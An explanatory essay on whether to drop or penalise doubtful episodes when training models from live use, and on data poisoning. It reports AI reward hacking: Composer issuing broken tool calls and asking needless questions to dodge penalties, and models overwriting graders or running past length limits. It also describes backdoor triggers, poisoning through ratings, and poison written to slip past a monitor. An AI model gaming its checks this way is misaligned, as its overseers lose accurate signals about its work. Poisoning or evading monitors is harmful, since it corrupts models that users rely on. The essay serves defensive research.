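Suppose that in some of the 200, the right answer depends on a detail the user left out, so correcting one reply teaches the system nothing about the next user. Others concern the new programming library from the earlier example, and users keep asking the same questions about it.

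| Kind of request | Episodes | Wrong answers | Later mistakes prevented by one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a detail | 60 | 36 | 0 |
| New library | 40 | 20 | 3 |
| Other | 100 | 24 | 1 |

The expected value of a review is the chance that the answer is wrong multiplied by the number of later mistakes a correction would prevent. This is 0 for a request with a missing detail, 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for the library and 0.24 × 1 = 0.24 for the rest. Suppose also that the model is least confident about the requests with missing details, where it is wrong most often.

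| Use of the 40 reviews | Wrong answers found | Later mistakes prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 least confident episodes | 24 | 0 |
| 40 random episodes | 16 | 17 |
| 30 about the library and 10 random | 19 | 49 |

Reviewing the least confident episodes finds the most errors but prevents no later mistakes, so a developer who judged reviewers by the number of errors they found would choose the worst of the three plans. The ten random reviews in the last plan prevent only about four later mistakes, but they show whether the groups and their error rates have changed. The developer doesn't know the last column of the first table in advance, but can estimate it from how often similar requests return.

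Reviewers make mistakes too. If they are wrong in one case out of ten, the 30 library reviews fix 13.5 of the 15 wrong answers and spoil 1.5 of the 15 right ones. The developer could instead have two people review 15 episodes and use only the answers they agree on. If the reviewers' errors were independent, that would fix about six answers and spoil almost none. Single reviews are better unless spoiling an answer does more than about five times as much harm as fixing one does good. On hard questions, two reviewers may well make the same mistake, which further weakens the case for double review. It is probably more useful to let reviewers say they can't tell, and to drop those episodes.

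The system can't hold all of the other 160 episodes. If it did so every day, the queue would reach 4,800 after 30 days, and a new episode at the back would wait 120 days. Cursor's Composer, which can get a new version as often as every five hours, could go through 576 versions in that time.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies a similar shortage at social networks. By the figures it cites, Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in 2023, or four million posts per reviewer. Platforms often send a post for review when its predicted harm falls between two fixed thresholds. Fixed thresholds overload reviewers on busy days and can leave them with too little to do on quiet ones.

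Their alternative admits a post to the review queue only if the harm that a review is expected to prevent outweighs the delay the post would cause for others. It estimates this delay from the number of similar posts already waiting, so as the queue grows, a review must be expected to prevent more harm for the post to be admitted.

This rule counts only the benefit of getting the current post right, but a review may be worth more for what it teaches the model about later posts. Lykouris and Weng therefore add a priority place for posts whose labels would teach the model most, and limit it to one post at a time so that these posts can't take up all the reviewers' time. They prove that the combined method performs close to the best possible under their assumptions, one of which is that reviewers are always right.

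An update filter acts after the user has a reply, so the main reason to review an episode is to improve later answers. Reviewers' time is still limited, and once several questions about the same library function are waiting, another adds little because a single correction may answer them all. The system could hold those episodes for a few days and, when the correction arrives, check whether it applies to each one. It can immediately drop requests that lack necessary details, unless the user's next message supplies them. For the other episodes, a test result or a clear complaint may still provide a training target. If only the model's own doubtful answer remains when an episode's time in the queue runs out, the system should drop the episode from training but keep a record so the developer can see which kinds of request never reach a reviewer.

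## What a model learns when its failures are left out

Dropping an episode because nobody can supply a reliable target can do harm, even though it adds nothing wrong to the training data. Each update changes how often the model produces each kind of episode, so if a filter drops one kind of failure while other kinds are penalized, training can make the dropped kind more common. Cursor ran into this problem with its coding agent, Composer.

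### Cursor's broken tool calls

Jackson and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its model Composer on real use. Composer works through tool calls, which are commands that read a file, edit it or run something in a terminal. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards, and uses these to update all the model's weights. It then tests the new version for serious regressions before releasing it. The whole cycle takes about five hours. Because the rewards are noisy, each round needs a large batch of sessions to make progress.

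Cursor measured Composer 1.5's gains with A/B tests, which give different users different versions. The share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor published no margins of error for these figures.

When Cursor trained its model Composer, it at first discarded episodes that contained invalid tool calls, which are calls that no tool can run. Composer then learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those episodes never brought a negative reward. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the episodes and counting the invalid calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer issued these calls deliberately, but ordinary training is enough to produce the habit without any intent. They don't say how common it became.

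The original rule did not involve uncertainty, since a program can tell for certain that a call is invalid. Throwing out unusable records is a routine part of cleaning data, but this rule did harm because the model's own behaviour could trigger it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder for a model to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users notice when the work isn't done. That is true only if users' complaints reach the training data. Here the filter removed the episodes in which a user would have had reason to complain, so the model could not learn of the problem even though Cursor's staff could.

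Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding environments before release, where it penalises several kinds of poor tool use. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) mentions a penalty for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished, and says that some tools check the details of a call more strictly in training than in the product. The team also watched for unplanned habits and added new rewards when it found them. At one point the model began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at another it used no tool except the terminal.

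### Why a dropped failure can beat an attempt

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. On a task where it succeeds 30% of the time, the average reward for trying is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If it makes a broken call instead, the episode is dropped and contributes nothing, which is better than −0.4. On a task with an 80% chance of success, trying averages 0.6, so a broken call is worse. The break-even point is 50%, which fits Cursor's observation that the broken calls appeared on tasks Composer would probably fail.

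Failed attempts make trying less probable. Because the probabilities of all the model's options must add up to 100%, the lost probability goes to the options that training leaves alone, including broken calls. The dropped episodes don't contribute to this increase, since they cause no update.

Under the simplified formula for majority votes, with β = 1, each full update multiplies the odds of a broken call against an attempt by e^0.4, or about 1.5. A model that starts by issuing a broken call 1% of the time on such tasks would do so 36% of the time after ten updates and 97% after 20. Real updates are smaller, and a real model has more than two options. The model must also tell hard tasks from easy ones, but probes that predict success before a model answers suggest that many models can do this to some extent.

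As in majority voting, most policy-gradient methods subtract a baseline, such as the average reward. A dropped episode still contributes zero, so it now counts as average. The model therefore gains from a drop whenever trying would earn less than the baseline on average. If it succeeds at 70% of its tasks, its average reward is 0.4. With that baseline, an attempt at the 30% task scores −0.8 on average. Even a task with a 60% chance of success becomes worth avoiding, because its average reward is only 0.2.

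A developer can instead calculate the baseline from several attempts at the same task. For each rule, the table shows how much better an attempt at the 30% task scores than a broken call. A negative number means training favours broken calls.

| Treatment of broken calls | Baseline | Attempt minus broken call |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | None | −0.4 |
| Drop them | Average over all tasks (0.4) | −0.8 |
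| Drop them | Average of the other attempts at this task (−0.4) | 0 |
| Drop them, but count them as −1 in the baseline | Average of all attempts at this task, half of them broken (−0.7) | 0.3 |
| Count them as −1 | Any of these | 0.6 |

If the developer counts broken calls as failures, the choice of baseline makes no difference on average, because the method subtracts the same number from both options. If the developer drops them but includes them in the baseline, the pressure against them weakens as they become rarer. An attempt scores 0.3 higher when half the calls are broken, but only 0.006 higher when 1% are. This rule could therefore stop the model from breaking every call, but would do little to prevent broken calls while they are rare.

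The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes simulated training with several attempts at each problem, which makes it easy to calculate a baseline for each task. A deployed system usually sees each request once, so its baseline has to come from some other estimate of the task's difficulty. If that baseline is too high, trying again looks worse than having the episode dropped from training.

### Answers that run out of space

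Dropping episodes can still change what a model learns in practice, even where the table shows a difference of zero. The best evidence comes from models that write long solutions to maths problems. Developers usually limit the length of a solution, and a solution that reaches the limit has no final answer to grade. They can drop it or count it as wrong.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares these choices for a model with seven billion parameters and a limit of about 8,000 tokens. At the start of training, about 40% of solutions were cut off by the limit. When the developers counted cut-off solutions as wrong, the share of them fell sharply and overall accuracy in training rose. When the developers dropped cut-off solutions and also left them out of the baseline, their share rose steadily and overall accuracy fell. Dropping them but keeping them in the baseline gave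 results in between.

The explanation is that overall accuracy is a product:

overall accuracy = share of solutions finished × accuracy of finished solutions

If the model finishes 60% of its solutions and half of those are right, its overall accuracy is 30%. If more of its solutions to hard problems then run past the limit, so that it finishes only 40%, accuracy among the finished ones might rise to 65% while overall accuracy falls to 26%. A filter that drops unfinished solutions rewards only accuracy among the finished ones, which did rise in the experiment. The Skywork developers call this a form of reward hacking, which means earning a higher score without doing the job the score is supposed to measure.

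Counting cut-off solutions as wrong also penalizes some that would have been right if the model had had more space. In the Skywork experiment, the accuracy of finished solutions dropped sharply during the first 100 steps, as the model learned to write less. The drop was temporary, and with a limit of 32,000 tokens, all the training rules led to the same accuracy. The model trained with penalties also used far fewer tokens, averaging about 5,400 per solution, compared with 12,500 before training.

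Some other developers had more success with dropping cut-off work. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that it made training more stable, because penalties for unfinished solutions added a lot of noise. But penalties worked better in the final stage, which had a limit of 32,000 tokens. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a comparison of training techniques, found that dropping helped substantially at a limit of 8,000 tokens but tended to make solutions longer at 20,000. Cursor saw no benefit in small trials and doesn't drop cut-off work, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*.

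These results may mean that dropping failed episodes makes sense when the developer's limit caused the failure. A tight limit cuts off many sound solutions, while a model still writing after 20,000 tokens has more often gone wrong. The Skywork result, which used a tight limit, doesn't fit this explanation well. A broken tool call is a simpler case, since no limit forces the model to make one and the call had no chance of turning out right.

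### Asking a question instead of editing

Cursor's other incident shows that a model can escape a penalty even when no filter removes the episode. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since code it hadn't written couldn't lower its reward. Asking never became the worse option, even when Composer rarely edited, because of a quirk in the reward function. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward function. It hasn't published the new version.

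Cursor couldn't count every question as a failure, because it wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. A developer could instead score the whole task and subtract a small penalty, such as 0.2, for each question. Suppose again that an immediate edit has a 30% chance of success and an average reward of −0.4. If the user's reply raises that chance to 80%, the average reward for asking first is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. It falls to −0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6 if the reply doesn't improve the edit's chance of success.

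To score episodes this way, the developer has to hold each one until its outcome is known. Waiting may suit agents as their tasks get longer. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to arrive less often but to be clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

It is sometimes right to give a model zero reward for doing nothing. Jackson and colleagues did this when Tab showed no suggestion, because a programmer who is typing loses little without one. But a user who asks Composer to fix a bug and gets a broken command has lost time and still has the bug. The reward for inaction should therefore depend on how much the user loses when the model does nothing.

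### Losses that let a model claim noise

A similar escape exists in regression, where a model predicts a number, such as how long a delivery will take. A common loss lets the model predict both a value μ and the variance σ² of the noise around it. For a true value y, the loss is

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

The first term divides the squared error by the predicted noise variance, so predicting a higher variance reduces the penalty for errors. The second term increases with the variance, but slowly. With an error of 4 and a variance of 1, the loss is 8. Raising the variance to 16 lowers the loss to 1.9, even though the error is still 4.

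Predicting more noise also weakens learning. The push on μ is the error divided by σ², so in this example it falls from 4 to 0.25. If the variance always matches the squared error, larger errors produce smaller pushes, and an error of 10 produces a push of only 0.1.

This is the right response when a point really is noisy, for the same reason that the Kalman filter gives a noisy observation a small gain. But the model estimates the noise from its own errors, and early in training many of those errors occur because it hasn't learned the pattern yet. Maximilian Seitzer and colleagues described this problem in 2022. They trained a network on a simple sine wave with very little noise, and it still fitted the curve badly after ten million updates. It had assigned a high variance to the parts it hadn't learned, so its errors there had little effect on further training.

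Their remedy multiplies each point's loss by a power of the predicted variance. In the version they recommend, this factor is σ, and training treats it as a constant so that the model can't lower its loss by changing it. The push on μ becomes the error divided by σ. If σ matches the size of the error, the push is 1 whether the error is 4 or 10, so hard points no longer get a weaker push than easy ones.

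Cursor's original filter gave Composer no penalty for a broken call, whereas this loss penalizes a regression model at least somewhat for predicting noise.

A filter that relies on a model's stated confidence could have the same weakness. If training penalises failures but the filter drops every answer with low stated confidence, the model has an incentive to state low confidence on hard tasks. That may make its stated confidence more accurate at first, but the model never learns to do those tasks. Counting every unsure answer as a failure instead rewards the model for sounding sure.

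When the outcome is known, the developer can avoid both problems by keeping the episode and scoring the stated confidence separately. One way to do this is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the model has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% gives an average penalty of 0.21, stating 0% gives 0.30, and stating 90% gives 0.57. The model therefore does best by stating its actual chance of being right, and it still gets a separate reward or penalty for the answer.

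### Dropping or penalising flagged episodes

The choice between dropping and penalising episodes also matters when an outside monitor flags them, even though the model doesn't set those flags directly. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied this choice in an artificial coding task in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems and left a loophole in the grading. The grader called a function named in the problem, and the model could write its own version of that function so that any answer passed. An answer counted as cheating if it passed this fake test but failed the real ones.

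In a first round, in December 2025, they did three training runs with each method. Without a monitor, the trained models cheated on about 79% of the test problems. With a perfect monitor, which used the experiment's own record of which answers involved cheating, penalising the flagged answers reduced cheating to about 0%, while dropping them reduced it to 0.9%. The difference was clearer with imperfect monitors. Across all levels of monitor accuracy, cheating rose above 20% in four of the runs that dropped flagged answers and only one of the runs that penalised them.

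At the same monitor accuracy, models trained by dropping flagged episodes scored 2.3% higher on the programming problems than models trained by penalizing them. Wrongly flagged episodes do more harm to coding ability when they are penalized than when they are dropped.

Even a correct flag can penalise good work, because the penalty applies to the whole answer. The problem grows with the length of the task. Cursor notes that a single run of its agent can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, so it is hard to tell from a low final reward which step went wrong. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor uses something closer to a correction than a general penalty. It writes a short hint that describes the desired improvement and applies it at the message where the model made the mistake, such as a bad tool call.

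Rewards help explain why dropping flagged answers fails more often with an imperfect monitor. In the coding task, an answer earned 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3 for passing the tests, so a successful cheat earned 3.5. The usual penalty for a flagged answer was 3. If the monitor is right 90% of the time, a cheat earns 0.5 when caught and 3.5 otherwise, for an average of 0.8. Wong and colleagues estimate that an honest attempt earned about 1.25, which is more than cheating earned on average. Dropping the flagged answers instead still removes 90% of the cheats, but every cheat left in the training data has earned the full 3.5.

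Dropping many answers also gives those remaining cheats more influence. In one run of the first round, the filter removed more than half of all answers.

### When a perfect monitor isn't enough

The full study ran each experiment ten times and trained for 400 steps instead of 200. Even with the perfect monitor, cheating took hold in four of the ten runs that used dropping. The 0.9% from the first round was therefore too low an estimate for longer training.

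In these runs, the filter removed every answer that met the definition of cheating, which required an answer to both replace the test and fail the real tests. Some answers replaced the test but also solved the problem. These stayed in the training data with a full reward, so the model kept learning to replace the test.

A small example shows how a penalty changes this. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a problem:

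| Answers | Number | Reward if cheats are dropped | Reward with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the test, fail the real ones | 8 | – | 0.5 |
| Replace the test, solve the problem | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Leave the test alone, solve the problem | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Leave the test alone, fail | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the eight cheats are dropped, the average reward of the other eight answers is 2. The two of these that replaced the test are each 1.5 above average, for a total push of 3 towards replacing it. If the cheats are kept and penalized, the average over all 16 answers is 1.25. The same two answers are now 2.25 above average, but the eight cheats are each 0.75 below it. The total is 4.5 − 6 = −1.5, so training now discourages the model from replacing the test. Dropping the cheats prevents this because they provide the only evidence against replacing the test.

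Wong and colleagues respond by dropping flagged answers and using a more sensitive monitor, which also removes many borderline answers. They tested this on a medical chat task that gave partial reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. Combined with easier training questions, the method reduced such agreement by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the faulty reward. Performance fell by only 1.2 points. However, at this setting the monitor flagged 48% of the harmless answers in a validation test. A simulation can easily replace those answers, but a deployed system would lose almost half of its good episodes.

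The results were worse for short biographies, where the model got more reward by inventing facts. A similar combination reduced the invention by only 9 points, and dropping episodes did slightly worse than penalizing them would have. Training against a monitor can also weaken the monitor, so Wong and colleagues recommend dropping episodes rather than penalizing them when the monitor uses the model's internal activations.

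### Removing bad examples before training starts

Dropping episodes worked best in an experiment where a different model had written the training data. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model could also edit the file that checked its answer. The researchers first trained several models to imitate 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which had passed the check. About 1.2% of them (fewer than 200) had passed by cheating.

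Those few examples were enough to affect the next stage of training, in which reinforcement learning rewarded the models for passing the check. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating on 96% of the puzzles. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before the imitation stage and changed nothing else, cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model honestly solved about 78% of the puzzles. No other method they tried did as well.

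They also tried leaving the examples in and penalising cheating during reinforcement learning. An honest solution earned a reward of 1, a failure earned 0, and a cheat earned 1 − p, where p was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. All three penalties brought cheating below 20%, and the model kept getting better at solving the puzzles honestly. Larger penalties worked faster, as one would expect from the rewards. When p = 0.25, an honest attempt has a higher expected reward than a cheat only if the model can solve the puzzle more than 75% of the time. When p = 0.75, that threshold falls to 25%.

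Dropping examples avoided Composer's problem here because the examples came from another model and the filter ran once, before training began. Qwen therefore couldn't escape a penalty by triggering the filter. Imitation also treats every example as something to copy, so removing a bad one is the obvious choice. A deployed model's own episodes differ in both respects, unless the developer uses them only as a fixed set of examples to imitate.

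Clean examples don't guarantee an honest model, though. Khalifa and colleagues put eight models straight into reinforcement learning without showing them any examples, and two discovered how to cheat. A penalty can deal with cheating that appears later, and in this task it needed only a program that detected changes to the files. Removing the bad examples required checking every solution against the original puzzle, but only once.

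## Data poisoning

Data poisoning means planting episodes or feedback in a model's training data to change the model in ways an attacker wants. Skipping uncertain or flagged episodes blocks some attacks, mostly crude ones. It does little against an attacker whose requests the model answers confidently and whose ratings look like anyone else's. An attacker who can get episodes flagged can also use the filter to keep good corrections out of training.

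### Who can attack, and with what

Developers use machine learning in spam filters and intrusion detectors so that these systems can adapt to new inputs, but attackers exploit that ability (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010).

Anyone with an account can submit episodes to a system that learns from its own use. A chatbot user controls the request and the reaction to the reply, but the model writes the reply. A contractor who writes training examples controls both sides of the conversation, and someone who plants a web page for developers to collect controls all of its text.

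Some attackers want a model to spread a false claim or write insecure code, while others want to make it useless, either in general or on one subject. In research on language models, the attack often aims to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. Standard tests rarely include the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass them.

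### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American, on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay had learned language from anonymised public data and would record its conversations to tailor its speech to each person. According to its website, Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it.

According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, Tay was posting racist and sexist messages within 24 hours, and Microsoft took it offline. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that a spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Tay at first parroted what users wrote and later produced offensive messages of its own.

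Accounts of Tay don't establish that its users corrupted it through training, although people often cite it as an example of this. Tay could repeat users' messages without learning from them, and its later messages could have come from stored conversations without any change to its weights. An uncertainty filter would have been a poor defence anyway, because a model can repeat a sentence with high confidence.

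### Spam filters

The record is much better for SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads when Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked it in 2008. SpamBayes learns from emails already labelled as good or spam. Apart from an adjustment for rare words, it gives each word the score

a / (a + b)

where a is the share of spam that contains the word and b is the share of good email that does. It then combines the scores of the most telling words in a new email and labels the email good, spam or unsure.

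Suppose a company's name appears in 20 of 5,000 good emails and in none of 5,000 spam emails, so its score is 0. A competitor sends 100 spam emails that mention the name, and the filter trains on them. The name now appears in 100 of 5,100 spam emails, or 2.0%, and still in 0.4% of good emails, so its score rises to 0.83. The filter may then block the company's next bid for a contract.

The attack emails in this example really are spam, so every label is correct. Checking the targets for mistakes would find nothing.

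Nelson and colleagues tested a narrow attack of this kind on 20 emails. Attackers who could guess 30% of the words in an expected email changed how SpamBayes classified it 60% of the time. A broad attack used emails containing tens of thousands of common words. When these emails made up 1% of the training set, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of good email.

A rule against training on unsure cases might have stopped much of the broad attack, though nobody tested this. An email that contains most of the dictionary includes words strongly associated with legitimate email and others strongly associated with spam, so SpamBayes should classify it as unsure. The narrow attack is harder to stop that way because its emails had headers copied from real spam, which would help SpamBayes classify them confidently as spam.

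### How much poison an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs to plant roughly the same number of documents to poison a large model as a small one. Researchers used to measure poisoning by its share of the training data, which suggested that large models were safer because an attacker would need to plant more. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase.

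Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained on 250 such documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text for the largest models, which received over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Souly and colleagues also poisoned the later fine-tuning stage, which is closer to learning from use. They trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. So a service can't count on a large amount of data from honest users to protect it from an attacker. In another experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, but they didn't test whether backdoors planted early survive a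 company's full safety training.

Other kinds of poisoning do depend on the share of the data that is poisoned. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers that carried a hidden liking for Catholicism. The effect was about the same with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000, which are both 40%. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on bad code or bad health advice made a model misbehave broadly only once 25% to 75% of the data was bad. Training on correct health advice for 35 steps almost completely reversed such damage.

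A likely reason for the difference is that clean episodes give the model evidence against a general change in attitude or behaviour but none against the backdoor, because they almost never contain the attacker's trigger. If so, heavy traffic protects a system against broad corruption but not against a change confined to one phrase or one obscure subject.

### Poisoning through ratings

A user who can only write prompts and rate responses can teach a model something false. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who prompts the model so that it sometimes makes a false statement, and gives it a thumbs-up whenever it does. They trained Zephyr, an open seven-billion-parameter model, on these ratings mixed with ordinary ones.

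In one test, the false claim was that an invented animal exists. After training on 2,000 ratings, 10% of them poisoned, the model chose the false description over the true one 51% to 65% of the time, up from 5%. In another test, the model chose fake financial news 34% of the time before the attack and 73% of the time after training on 100 poisoned ratings and 10,000 clean ones. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer watching that score would not have noticed the attack.

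The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it repeated the false facts in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to teach. After training on 200 poisoned ratings, the model wrote the insecure version in 60% of its solutions, perhaps because it could already write code that way and training only had to make it do so more often. A different training method also reduced the effect of the attack. Commercial systems may have protections that Hillel and colleagues couldn't test.

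This attack works best when the model is undecided, which gives an uncertainty filter some chance of stopping it. Let p be the probability that the model produces the false statement in the attacker's conversation. The attacker can reward the statement only when it appears, and in a simple policy-gradient method each reward raises its log-odds in proportion to 1 − p. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to

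p(1 − p)

which is largest at p = 50%. A filter that samples several answers and compares them would find that they disagree, and could drop the episode.

But the filter only slows the attack, because the attacker can word the request to make the false statement more likely. If the filter drops every answer with a probability below 75%, an attacker who raises the false statement's probability to 75% gets a push of 0.19 per attempt instead of 0.25. An attack that took 100 attempts then takes 133. With a threshold of 90%, it takes 278.

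### Poison that passes screening

Flags from a monitor fail in a different way, because the monitor misses episodes whose harm it can't detect. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned and also pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

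The test deliberately favoured Claude by letting it practise against the monitor, which is only one of Anthropic's defences. An ordinary user usually can't find out whether an episode passed the monitor. The advantage of such practice is a good reason for developers not to tell users which episodes they train on.

A monitor can miss poisoned data even when it is designed to detect that particular poison. Draganov and colleagues told one model to love a certain country, religion or politician and to answer everyday questions briefly. They removed every answer that seemed to favour the target and trained other models on the rest, such as "59°" in reply to a request to convert a temperature. When asked about its favourites, a Llama model trained on the pro-Reagan data gave the answers the attack was meant to produce 74% of the time, compared with 0% after clean training.

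None of the 11 defences applied to the data reliably stopped the attack. One used a judge model that knew exactly how the attack worked, and another had a different model reword every answer. But the attacker in the main experiments supplied the entire dataset, so the result applies better to a company that buys training data than to one that learns from many separate users.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

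A developer might test a suspicious batch by training a copy of the model on it and checking the copy for harm. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* how a harmful batch can pass this test. They told a Qwen3 model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The 5,000 resulting examples contained no German words, and a second copy of the model trained on them never answered in German.

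They then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German for 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others. Extra training on the poisoned examples alone, for the same number of steps, had no such effect.

The explanation is that Michael's name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned examples, so training can link the German habit to the task. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, and the habit stays hidden. The clean examples contain the same task without the name or the habit, which leaves the name as the only thing that predicts it. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple model, where the share of the habit that appears in prompts with the trigger is

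L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + qm))

Here n is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% for the 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added.

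The same thing happened with harmful behaviour, though less strongly. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading under a system prompt that asked for this. After training on these examples alone, the trained model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When a fifth of the examples were poisoned and the rest were clean answers to similar tasks, the rate rose to 15.7%. Using maths problems as the clean data produced no increase.

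In a deployed system, honest users would supply the matching clean examples, and an update filter would let most of them through. The evidence so far comes mainly from two small language models and from poison that researchers built, so nobody knows how often real traffic would produce such a mixture of poisoned and clean examples.

### Blocking good corrections

An attacker may want to keep a model from learning something. For instance, a seller of insecure software could try to get corrections about the software flagged so that a coding model keeps recommending it.

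The spam attack on a competitor's bid worked this way. In 2006, Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok described a similar "allergy attack" on a network security system that wrote its own rules for blocking suspicious traffic. The attacker first behaves suspiciously, then sends traffic that resembles legitimate traffic, so the system learns to block the legitimate traffic too.

Blocking corrections can take far less effort than teaching a model something false. In the earlier example, the model gives 20 wrong answers a day about a new programming library, and reviewers could correct them. If a single user's flag is enough to drop an episode, an attacker can keep all of those corrections out of training with 20 clicks a day, without writing anything convincing or outweighing any other data. If the filter uses the model's own confidence, contradictory ratings could also block corrections by keeping the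 model unsure about the library.

Holding flagged episodes for review helps only if the reviewers can keep up. Suppose the attacker also submits and flags 980 harmless episodes a day. Reviewers who check 40 of the 1,000 flagged episodes at random will reach, on average, fewer than one of the 20 corrections.

A developer should therefore treat flags as untrusted feedback too. Reviewers can track how often each user's flags are right, and the system can ignore flags from users with a poor record. A correction that a reviewer or a test has confirmed should stay in training unless another reviewer removes it.

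### What each defence assumes

**Limits per user** depend on accounts being hard to obtain. If spreading a false claim takes 100 poisoned ratings, an attacker limited to five per account needs 20 accounts. The limit also has to cover a long period. A system that updates every five hours and accepts one rating per user in each update takes nearly five a day from the same person, or 100 in three weeks. Tight limits also discard feedback from honest people who use the system all day.

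**Agreement between users** is a useful check only if the users are independent and several of them care about the same thing. The people who abused Tay coordinated their efforts, so counting how many users agreed would not have helped much. Agreement is also weak protection on obscure subjects. Nobody but the attacker has a reason to ask about an invented animal, so three accounts that agree about it may all belong to the same person. The rule would also discard a correct answer that only one expert knows. It works best for common questions, where an attacker would have to outnumber many honest users, but it can't correct a sincere mistake that most users share.

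A developer who relies on **provenance**, a record of where each episode came from, must be able to tell which sources are trustworthy. A paid contractor may look trustworthy but be an attacker. The record is useful even then, because the developer can use it to find everything else from a bad source and remove it before the next update.

Keeping this record out of the model's training text is safer. In the experiment with German answers, the habit disappeared in all nine versions where Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the prompts. They suggest removing or standardising templates and tags that identify a source, although they haven't tested this as a defence.

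**Reject on negative impact** tests what an episode does instead of what it looks like. Nelson and colleagues tried it on SpamBayes:

1. Draw 20 training emails and 50 test emails from a trusted pool.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the new email.
3. Compare their mistakes on the test emails.
4. Repeat this five times with different draws, and reject the new email if the average harm is large.

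Each email from the broad attack caused at least 6.8 more good emails to be misclassified, while ordinary spam caused at most 4.4. A threshold between the two caught every attack email without a false alarm. The method failed against the narrow attack because that attack targeted a future email, which couldn't be in the test set.

The test thus assumes that harm appears in the developer's test cases and that one example is enough to reveal it. A backdoor violates both assumptions. The test cases are unlikely to contain the trigger, and by the formula for L, a single poisoned example among 100,000 clean ones transmits less than 0.1% of the habit. Retraining a large language model for every episode would also take far too much compute. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) investigates a method that needs less compute, which checks whether a training example pushes the weights in the same direction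 as a known harmful output would. This method works only if the developer has already seen the harmful output.

It makes more sense to test all the episodes from one source together, mixed with the clean data they would normally join. In the German example, this test would have revealed the habit if some of the test prompts had mentioned Michael. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can look for words and formats that are common in that source but rare elsewhere, and include them in the test prompts.

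## Testing updates before release and undoing them after

Training a copy of the model on a suspicious batch and then testing the copy also works for ordinary updates. The developer then judges an update by its effects, not each episode by its confidence score or flags. The process has six steps:

1. Hold doubtful episodes in a separate store.
2. Train a candidate version on the rest while the current version keeps serving users.
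3. Test the candidate on a fixed set of tasks and on held cases whose right answers have since become known.
4. Release it to a small share of users.
5. Watch for complaints, errors and changes in behaviour.
6. Restore the previous version if something goes wrong.

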